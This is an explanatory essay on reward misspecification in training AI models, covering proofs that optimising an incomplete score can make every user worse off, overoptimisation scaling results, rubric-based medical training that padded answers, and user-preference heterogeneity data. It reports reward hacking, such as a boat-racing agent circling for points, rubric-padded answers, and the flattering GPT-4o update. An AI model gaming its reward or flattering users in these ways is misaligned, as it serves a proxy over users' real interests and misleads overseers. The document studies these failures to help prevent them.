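Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-constant reward ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing any true preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. When each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, the policies must not all lie on one line. On a line, every non-constant reward ranks the policies in either the true order or its exact reverse, so one that changes the ranking must reverse true preferences.

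This kind of safety can disappear when the robot gets another option. Suppose it can also choose to clean the attic on only one day in ten. The reward for attic and bedroom gives that policy an average of 0.1 a day and gives 0 to cleaning only the kitchen every day, although the owner values the kitchen policy ten times as much. A language model can usually make an answer a sentence longer or shorter, so its full range of options is more like the robot's expanded set. A system that selects the best of a few finished drafts is more like the robot with its original options.

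A one-attribute score can also work well if the attributes rise together. Suppose a model usually writes answers at (3, 3), (5, 4) and (8, 5). Its more thorough answers are also briefer, perhaps because they are better drafted, and Ada, Ben and Cai all rank them just as the thoroughness score does. But if training leads the model to write P, at (10, 0), the score will rank P first, even though everyone prefers Q, at (8, 5). A link between attributes in a model's ordinary output may not hold for the unusual outputs that training produces.

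*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that requiring a score never to reverse a true preference is too restrictive. Its alternative, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), requires only that the score be correlated with the true reward on the outputs of some reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs if maximising the score gives a lower true reward than the reference policy did.

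By this standard, P would count as hacking for only one of the three users. If the original model wrote its three usual answers equally often, average utility was 14.7 for Ada, 9.3 for Ben and 13.3 for Cai. P gives them 20, 10 and 10, so only Cai is worse off than before training. But Q would have been better than P for all three, so comparing an output only with the old model's can miss an improvement for everyone.

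### The shape of the frontier

The frontier is the set of available answers that no other answer attribute-dominates. Its shape determines how much thoroughness the system must give up to gain brevity. Everyone rejects P because switching to Q gives up only 0.4 units of thoroughness for each unit of brevity gained, and even Ada, who is the least willing to make the trade, would give up 0.5.

Suppose the system can produce any answer on the quarter-circle t² + b² = 100, where t and b are not negative. The thoroughness score is highest at (10, 0). From there, raising brevity from 0 to 1 lowers thoroughness by only 0.05, and raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowers thoroughness by just 0.0005. Even someone who weighs thoroughness a hundred times as heavily as brevity would accept the second change. Any group in which everyone puts some positive weight on brevity will therefore have an answer that they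 all prefer to (10, 0), though training may pass through better answers before reaching that point.

On the straight frontier t + b = 10, gaining a unit of brevity means losing a full unit of thoroughness. Ada would give up only half a unit, so (10, 0) is her favourite answer and is not user-dominated. Changing the frontier has removed the failure, with the same score and users as before. Cai would still much prefer (0, 10), so the remaining problem is a disagreement between users.

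The shape also affects what happens when a designer gives the missing attribute a small weight in the score. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) points out that on a round disk, the extreme point (1, 0) is efficient, but only weights that ignore the second goal select it. So on the quarter-circle, any weight on brevity moves the highest-scoring answer away from (10, 0). On shapes with flat sides and corners, every efficient point is the best one for some strictly positive weights, so a small weight on brevity may change nothing. For example, P still scored highest under 3t + b.

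Moving away from the extreme may still not be enough. On the quarter-circle, 3t + b is highest at about (9.5, 3.2), where Ada's utility is 22.1, Ben's is 12.6 and Cai's is 15.8. All three utilities are higher at about (8.9, 4.5), where they are 22.4, 13.4 and 17.9. Every score with an exchange rate below 0.5 leads to a user-dominated answer on this frontier, because moving a little towards Ada's favourite point benefits all three users.

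A dent in the frontier causes a different problem, in which a weighted sum misses a seemingly sensible compromise. If the original menu also had an answer V, at (6.4, 6.4), V would not be user-dominated, because Cai prefers it to Q and Ada prefers it to R. But no weighted sum of thoroughness and brevity would select it. Q and R average 6.5 on each attribute, so at least one of them always scores higher than V. Raimundo and Von Zuben prove that this happens whenever a mixture of other options dominates an efficient one.

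*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (Kunze, La Torre and Marsiglio, 2019) describes the conditions under which the problem disappears. If the set of choices has no gaps or dents and each goal is a concave function of the choice, every efficient option is best for some set of weights, some of which may be zero. Letting the system choose at random can also remove the problem. Tossing a coin between Q and R would give Ada and Cai an average utility of 19.5 each and Ben 13, compared with 19.2, 19.2 and 12.8 from V. People might still prefer V as a reliable compromise, since average utility ignores any dislike of uncertainty.

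### Users whose exchange rates vary

So far, each user has been willing to trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. A one-attribute score is more likely to cause unanimous rejection if users value each extra unit of an attribute less as an answer gains more of it. As training continues to trade brevity for thoroughness, each gain in thoroughness then matters less to users and each loss of brevity matters more.

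Suppose Ada's utility is 2√t + √b, Ben's is √t + √b and Cai's is √t + 2√b. On the straight frontier, all three now prefer (8, 2) to (10, 0), which was Ada's favorite before. Ada's utility rises from 6.3 to 7.1, Ben's from 3.2 to 4.2 and Cai's from 3.2 to 5.7. The constant-rate test understates the danger for users like these.

A lawyer who needs every relevant case, by contrast, may find an answer worthless if its thoroughness is below 9. P would be the only useful answer on the original menu for that lawyer, so it would not be user-dominated, no matter how tedious everyone else found it.

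When utilities are smooth curves, we can still apply the cone test near a particular answer. We replace each user's fixed weights with marginal values, which measure how much a tiny increase in each attribute would be worth to that user at that point. If the score's weights lie outside the cone of these marginal values, and some small change would please everyone, then some small change both benefits every user and lowers the score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a related result for two measures of how good a policy is. If some small change raises one measure and lowers the other, and the system can vary its policy in every direction, then the two measures must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

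The local test applies only to nearby answers that the system can produce. At (10, 0) on the quarter-circle, the system can give up a little thoroughness for brevity. If the menu contains only P, Q, R and S, no other answer is close to P, so we have to compare the users' utilities for the four answers directly.

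## What harder optimisation of an incomplete score does

The preference-cone test concerns the answer with the highest possible score, but training approaches that answer gradually. Training may first improve answers for everyone, then improve them for some users while making them worse for others, and finally make them worse for everyone while the score keeps rising.

### How training goes too far

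Suppose again that the system can produce any answer on the quarter-circle t² + b² = 100 and starts in the middle, at (7.07, 7.07). Training on thoroughness alone moves it along the curve to (10, 0).

| Thoroughness | Brevity | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Cai's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.2 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 8.94 | 4.47 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 9.90 | 1.41 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
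| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Until thoroughness reaches 8.94, Ada gains while Ben and Cai lose, so the users disagree about whether training should continue. At 8.94, a small gain in thoroughness reduces brevity by twice as much, which is the largest loss Ada will accept. Further training hurts all three, and every answer it produces is user-dominated because all three prefer (8.94, 4.47). Beyond (9.90, 1.41), even Ada is worse off than before training began.

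The score doesn't show either turning point. Average utility doesn't either, because it falls from the first step. A developer would have to track different users separately to see where disagreement turns into unanimous rejection.

A weaker system might start inside the curve, at (5, 5), where it can gain thoroughness without losing brevity, so early training could benefit everyone.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

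In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this kind of decline is certain. They consider one person whose utility depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each. The score depends on only J of those attributes, where J < L, and also rises with each.

A resource constraint limits what the system can achieve. A state of the world is possible only if a function C, which rises with every attribute, is at most 0. Once C reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint and eventually pushes the score as high as possible. These are the only assumptions about how the system works.

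Designers could avoid the problem by putting all L attributes into the score, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that they usually can't. It compares a reward to a contract. Economists have long recognised that contracts leave things out because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting is costly, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters. Designers of rewards face similar limits. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle, hitting targets that earned points, without finishing the race.

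Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, and score higher.

That isn't always bad, because the floor may be high enough. If a length limit kept brevity at 5 or more, training on the quarter-circle would end at (8.66, 5). Ada's utility would be 22.3, higher than at the start, and no other answer would suit all three users better.

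The second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, then for any u, however low, any incomplete score and any attribute missing from that score, a low enough floor for the attribute guarantees that optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below u.

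The proof resembles that of the first theorem. Compactness guarantees a highest score among the states with utility of at least u. From a state with that score, the system can lower the missing attribute a little and raise one that the score includes, which gives a score that no state with utility of at least u can match. Once the score passes this level, utility must be below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, some incomplete score can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to some fixed level or higher.

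A linear budget such as t + b ≤ 10 fails the condition if the attributes can fall without limit. Ada could forever trade one unit of brevity for one of thoroughness and gain a unit of utility each time. The guarantee holds only if such trades eventually become bad, either because people value each extra unit less or each extra unit uses more of the budget. The paper combines these two effects in an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility from a small increase divided by the amount of budget it uses.

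### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is the hardest. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

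Suppose the four attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), so that utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the first two, utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1), and ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The paper finds the same eventual loss whichever pair of attributes is measured.

However, the example does not show unlimited harm. Its formula fits the model's assumptions only while no attribute is negative, because a sum of squares does not rise with an attribute that is below zero. If attributes cannot fall below zero, utility at the end of training cannot be lower than 14.1.

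### From one person to many

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the preferences of several people to future work, but their second theorem extends easily to any finite group whose members all meet its condition. For any one attribute that the score leaves out, and with u set to each person's utility before training, the theorem gives each person a threshold for the floor, and its proof gives each a critical score. If the floor is below the lowest threshold and the score passes the highest critical score, everyone is worse off than at the start. The final output is then user-dominated, as long as the system could still produce the original one.

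For example, suppose the budget is e^t + e^b ≤ 2 and the system starts at (0, 0), where Ada, Ben and Cai all have utility 0. Thoroughness can never exceed 0.69, but brevity can fall to its floor. Training on thoroughness makes Ben and Cai worse off than at the start if the floor is below 0. It makes all three worse off only if the floor is below about −0.96. With a floor of −1, Ada, Ben and Cai end with utilities of −0.02, −0.51 and −1.51. With a floor of −5, they end with −3.6, −4.3 and −9.3.

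The group has to be finite because an infinite set of thresholds may have no lowest member. If there were a user with weights (n, 1) for every whole number n, the thresholds would go down forever. Real systems have finitely many users, but a single user who strongly favours thoroughness could have a threshold lower than any real answer can reach. Dana, who puts no weight on brevity, doesn't meet the condition, and training on thoroughness never harms her. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real system will reach the point where every user is harmed. Whether it does depends on how long and tedious its answers can get, and on how much users' weights differ.

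### Limiting the impact or updating the score

One of the paper's remedies is to stop the system from changing the attributes that the score leaves out. The designer can then use the person's own utility as the score, treating those attributes as constants, so that every gain in score is a gain in utility.

When the score contains one attribute, keeping the unscored attributes fixed also works for a group. If the system starts at (5, 2) and has to keep brevity at 2, training on thoroughness takes it to (9.80, 2), and all three users gain. The result is still user-dominated, because they would all prefer (8.94, 4.47). The remedy also requires the system to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

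The other remedy is to update the score. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and keeps the score, replaces it or switches the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because before the first check the system might do enormous damage to an attribute the score omits for a tiny gain in score. Switching the system off immediately therefore gives the best guaranteed result.

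The paper therefore adds the assumption that the system is efficient, so it lowers a missing attribute only when that helps raise the score. If the score covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the score then also improve utility. The person can repeat the process with a new set of attributes as the sensitivities change. This works only if the system moves slowly compared with the checks, the person can judge the sensitivities, and the system doesn't interfere with updates. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state but requires both sets of assumptions.

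Members of a group can disagree about how to update the score. On the quarter-circle, thoroughness is the more sensitive attribute for Cai until it reaches 4.47, for Ben until 7.07 and for Ada until 8.94. Between 4.47 and 8.94, they disagree about which attribute the score should reward. Outside that range they all agree, so updates could keep the system away from points where everyone is worse off, but would not determine where it should stop within the range.

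A simpler safeguard is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that maximises an imperfect reward based only on outcomes with a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent does worse than the uninformed policy unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about people's preferences. But an agent whose reward contains little of this information can still do better than the uninformed policy if its optimisation is limited by the right amount.

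Their main theorem assumes that the agent learns nothing about one outcome's value from another's. That is a strong assumption, because people who dislike one rambling answer will probably dislike a similar one. A second theorem relaxes it by letting the agent apply what it learns about one outcome to others in the same group, but not to outcomes in other groups.

### How much optimisation a learned score can support

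The best-known experiments on this problem use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, optimise answers against the smaller one, and score the results with the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the gold score first rises and then levels off or falls as answers move further from those of the original model.

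Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory predicts that the true gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit, and it may do harm.

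One study trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, it generated 8,192 answers, drew samples of various sizes from them, and selected the answer in each sample that the small model scored highest. The best gold score achieved with M comparisons closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

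These experiments measure overshoot, but not whether every user would reject the outputs. They use a single gold score to represent all users, so they cannot show whether a decline in that score means worse outputs for every user or only for some.

Harder optimisation also does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the score's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation makes more common.

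Accuracy can fall early in training even as the score rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its training score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence from the original model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model would not have been enough to prevent the drop. On a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers also had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

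This result comes closer than most of the evidence to showing outputs that every user would reject, because almost everyone with a legal question wants a correct answer. But the study measured accuracy, not users' preferences.

### Checklists that reward saying more

Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. A language model checks each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the items the answer satisfies. Even a long rubric can lack an item for brevity.

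Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions this way. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content.

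If users' preferences are a weighted sum of the four qualities, a user who values all four equally loses 3.79 points on these averages. The trained model is better only for a user who weighs completeness more than about 4.5 times as heavily as each of the other three. Every user would reject the change only if none of them weighs completeness that heavily.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds an even larger reversal in medicine and tests several explanations for it. In its experiments, an AI judge scored answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how much of a detailed rubric an answer satisfies. Appropriateness is whether the answer meets separate criteria written by doctors, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

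| Training of the medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of rubric items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that count only if every item holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |

After ordinary rubric training, answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the loss. The weighted sum lets a model make up for missing the crucial advice by adding easy items. Grouping the items removes some of that incentive and recovers about a third of the loss.

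A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

The effect depends on the task. In creative and practical writing, two AI judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model in almost every comparison. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model about 90% of the time and the other only about 1%. The judges disagreed too much for either to represent all users.

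### Length as a hidden measure

A learned reward may depend on length even if its designers didn't intend it to. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how strongly a model can respond to such a dependence. The researchers used another model's estimate of an answer's correctness as the reward, and tried four strengths of correction for its bias towards short answers. With no correction, answers became 35.2% shorter during training. With partial corrections, their length changed by −4.2% and +12.8%, and with the full correction they became 33.6% longer. Neither shortening nor lengthening the answers made them more correct. Training directly on such a score could also lower the model's result on a set of tests, from 21.2 before training to 16.2 after.

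Penalising length can move the problem to another attribute. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

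Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a penalty on length discourages the model from expressing doubt, because doing so takes words. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the designer has added one attribute to the score, but others are still missing. Users who want shorter answers might accept a small loss of accuracy, so even this result may not be one that everyone rejects.

Correcting a bias can shift it elsewhere, and tests on a fixed collection of answers can miss this because training produces new kinds of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a shift from a successful correction. They recommend testing the trained model itself and measuring other attributes as well as the corrected one. They reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to rule out a shift.

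### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It does not say how much each change contributed.

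OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations mostly looked good, and in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become part of the reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting flaws in that reward.

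The published evidence doesn't show that every user was worse off, and the A/B tests suggest that many preferred the updated GPT‑4o, at least at first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit all of them. Some would very likely have chosen to keep the update.

The case for unanimous rejection would be stronger if it rested on users' informed preferences. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users who enjoyed the praise might have rejected it once they saw how it affected their decisions. But OpenAI published no comparison of the same users' views before and after they saw those effects.

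### A Pinterest experiment that hurt less active users

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of harm to one group. Pinterest shows people a feed of images, and the researchers wanted it to show fewer images that people open and quickly abandon. They trained the ranking system to predict which images someone would close within a second without taking further action, and ranked those images lower.

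Overall results for the main feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and return visits trended down among less active users, whom Pinterest calls non-core. A one-second limit suited core users, whose chance of saving an image or taking another useful action rose sharply after about a second. For non-core users that rise came at about half a second, so the system was treating some of their interest as dislike.

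The researchers then kept the one-second limit for core users, gave non-core users a half-second limit, and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test, the number of sessions with a meaningful action rose 0.16% in both groups. Total time spent rose 0.46% for core users and 0.24% for non-core users.

The overall improvement suggests that core users gained from the original limit. If they did, then although the first version harmed one group compared with the old feed, not every user would have rejected it in favour of that feed.

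The comparison with the second version is less clear. Core users kept the same limit and non-core users got a better one, so the change may have helped one group without hurting the other. In that case the first version would fail strong Pareto at the level of group averages, even though it improved the overall figures. But the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two versions, and more time on the site does not necessarily mean a person prefers the feed.

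## How differently people weigh the attributes of AI answers

The weights for Ada, Ben and Cai are invented. For real users, the preference cone depends on how much their weights differ in direction. Several recent studies estimate this from people's ratings, choices and votes.

### Twelve features of 29,347 answers

The most detailed estimates come from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four language models at the start of each conversation, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Half the participants held six conversations or fewer.

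Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer from its text alone and estimated how ratings change with each feature when the others stay the same. They compared only answers to the same prompt, so that a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. They also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. They let the weight on each feature vary between people and between conversations by the same person.

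| Feature | Average weight | Spread between people | Spread between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Phrases introducing other viewpoints | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
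| Density of numbers and capitalized words | −0.51 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Positive tone | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Praise or validation of the user | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Warnings and caveats | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The average weight is the change in rating, in points, when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The spreads are standard deviations of the weights. They are in a different unit because the researchers first divided each person's ratings by how much those ratings vary. Without this step, someone who uses the whole scale may seem to care more about everything than someone who stays between 40 and 60, even if both would trade one feature for another at the same rate.

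In this second unit, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. Someone one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 0.40, and someone one standard deviation below has a weight of 0.06. If both care equally about relevance, their exchange rates between length and relevance differ by a factor of more than six, compared with four for Ada and Cai. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

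The differences between people were statistically significant for six of the 12 features tested. Five remained significant after a correction for multiple tests: length, refusals, coherence, density, and the use of lists and headings. Similarity to the user's self-description was significant only before the correction.

For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Some of this variation was shared across participants. They gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and gave relevance less weight for controversial topics. Adjusting for these patterns hardly changed how much people differed in the weight they gave length, so those differences do not simply reflect the kinds of prompts they write.

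The answers in PRISM were short, with a median of 57 words, because the models were told to stay under 50. The positive weight on length therefore shows that people tended to prefer, say, 80 words to 40, but not how they would rate an exhaustive answer like P. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so the weight on length probably combines a liking for thoroughness with a dislike of extra reading.

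### Why one person's weights are hard to estimate

Chen and colleagues also randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights from each half. If the estimates were reliable, the two sets of weights would agree, but their average correlation was 0.021, which is close to zero.

This is compatible with real differences between people. An estimate of one person's weight combines the average weight, that person's stable difference from it, the peculiarities of a few conversations, and randomness in the ratings. Half of a typical history is only three conversations with about 11 rated answers, too few for the peculiarities and randomness to average out. They largely do average out across 1,396 people, so the researchers can estimate how much people differ without knowing which person has which weight.

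A simulation supports this explanation. It assumed stable differences of the estimated size and used the same number of ratings per person, and the two halves correlated at only 0.044 for length. That implies errors almost five times as large as the real differences between people. If the errors in separate conversations are independent, it would take about 65 conversations per person for real differences to make up half of the variance in the estimates.

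Chen and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets in which people did not differ consistently in how much weight they gave to length. The test statistic never rose above 5.7 in these simulations, compared with 103 in the real data. But a second method, which makes fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to rule out zero variation in the weight people give to length. The evidence for stable differences therefore depends on the statistical model being roughly right.

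Individual estimates are too poor to add much to predictions. A model that used the same weights for everyone correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of unseen answers. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they brought back 530 PRISM participants to rate new models. Training on everyone's pooled preferences raised ratings by 4.3 points out of 100, and adapting the model to each individual added only 1.5.

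Asking people for their weights does not easily solve the problem. PRISM participants rated how important various attributes were to them, but those who gave an attribute high priority did not, on average, put more weight on the text feature meant to capture it. They did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. Specific requests were more informative about length, since people who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

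### When the answers on offer are too alike

A comparison of two answers can reveal how much weight a person gives an attribute only if the answers differ in that attribute. In the Bradley-Terry formula, anything the answers have in common cancels out of the difference in rewards.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai compare only pairs of equally brief answers. Each tends to pick the more thorough one, so a reward for thoroughness alone fits their choices as well as one that also counts brevity. Training on that reward would lead to P, even though all three prefer Q. More comparisons of this kind would not reveal the problem.

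In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show that this is a practical concern. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had selected three of the answers to differ along one of two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to self-expression.

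Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range, meaning they scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model.

Developers usually collect comparisons by drawing several answers independently from one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers drawn this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a security-minded one. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

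Deliberately varying the answers made preferences much easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose answers according to one of the four values, then trained models on its choices. When the answers were drawn independently, the trained models expressed that value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. With the deliberately varied answers, this rose to about 70–90% of the time. The researchers knew the judge's preferences in advance, so the failure with independently drawn answers must have come from the answers the judge had to choose from.

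The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so we can measure how much they disagree. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. This makes each person's weights easier to estimate, though the estimates are probably still imprecise.

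The same limit applies to ordinary style features. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for analysing such datasets, bold and italics were relevant to 60% of comparisons in a collection of general chatbot votes but only 2% in PRISM. A small estimated weight on bold text in PRISM would therefore be weak evidence that people don't care about it.

### Communities and exchange rates

Online communities offer another way to study differences in weights, because their members vote on one another's comments. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two comments would get more net votes in 45 Reddit communities. They considered 19 attributes, including verbosity, humour, empathy and respect for tradition.

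To teach small models to recognise an attribute, the researchers had a large model rewrite comments to show more or less of that attribute without changing their meaning. Another model learned how much attention to give each attribute in each community. Verbosity was among the most important attributes in AskHistorians, where people expect well-researched answers, while sarcasm and directness were among the most important in RoastMe, where people invite insults. Overall, the model predicted 84.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without the attributes.

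The attention given to an attribute is never negative, so it shows how much the attribute matters but not whether the community wants more or less of it. In a separate check, the correlation between verbosity and votes was 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs, a community for animated images. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that AskHistorians may want more verbosity and HighQualityGifs less.

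Knowing which attributes matter to people, and whether they want more or less of each, does not show how much of one they would trade for another. Kirk and colleagues come closer by estimating how several traits relate to ratings at once. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on traits such as specificity (concrete, tailored content) and sycophancy. With length held constant, one more point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy. The average participant therefore valued a point of specificity about as much as 2.2 points of sycophancy, but this average does not show how much the rate varies between people. Kirk and colleagues also asked what people would pay for each model, but those prices cover all of a model's attributes together.

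Another approach is to ask people directly what they would trade. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), a survey of 77 people about energy use by chatbots, 84.4% favoured making chatbots use less energy. If that meant lower performance, 39.0% would still choose the efficient model, 31.2% would not and 29.9% were unsure. Most people in this small sample wanted lower energy use, but they differed on whether to give up performance for it. *Personality over Precision* (2025) reports a similar split over accuracy. People who trusted ChatGPT highly and found it very human-like were more willing than others to trade factual accuracy for human-like conversation.

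### Different weights, different contexts and noise

Disagreement is common in the data that developers use to train reward models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets in which people disagreed about more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. But disagreement can come from different weights, different situations or partly random choices, and each affects the preference cone differently.

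When users weigh attributes differently, the cone is wider, so more scores are safe on every menu. If everyone values relevance but people disagree about length, a reward for relevance alone can be safe, just as the thoroughness score was for two users with opposite tastes in formality.

The same group can have a different cone for each kind of task. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cai all give thoroughness and brevity weights of (1, 2) for quick questions and (2, 1) for reports. Because they agree on each kind of task, each cone is a single ray. If a designer mixes the two kinds of data, the cone appears to include every exchange rate from 0.5 to 2, and the score t + b looks safe. But for a quick question, t + b ranks an answer at (9, 5) above R, at (5, 8), by 14 to 13, even though all three users prefer R by 21 to 19. The designer should therefore test each kind of task separately.

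The Reddit results could reflect differences in how people weigh attributes or differences in context. The same person might reward a long comment about history and a short joke under an animated image, so communities could reward different things even if their members weigh attributes the same way.

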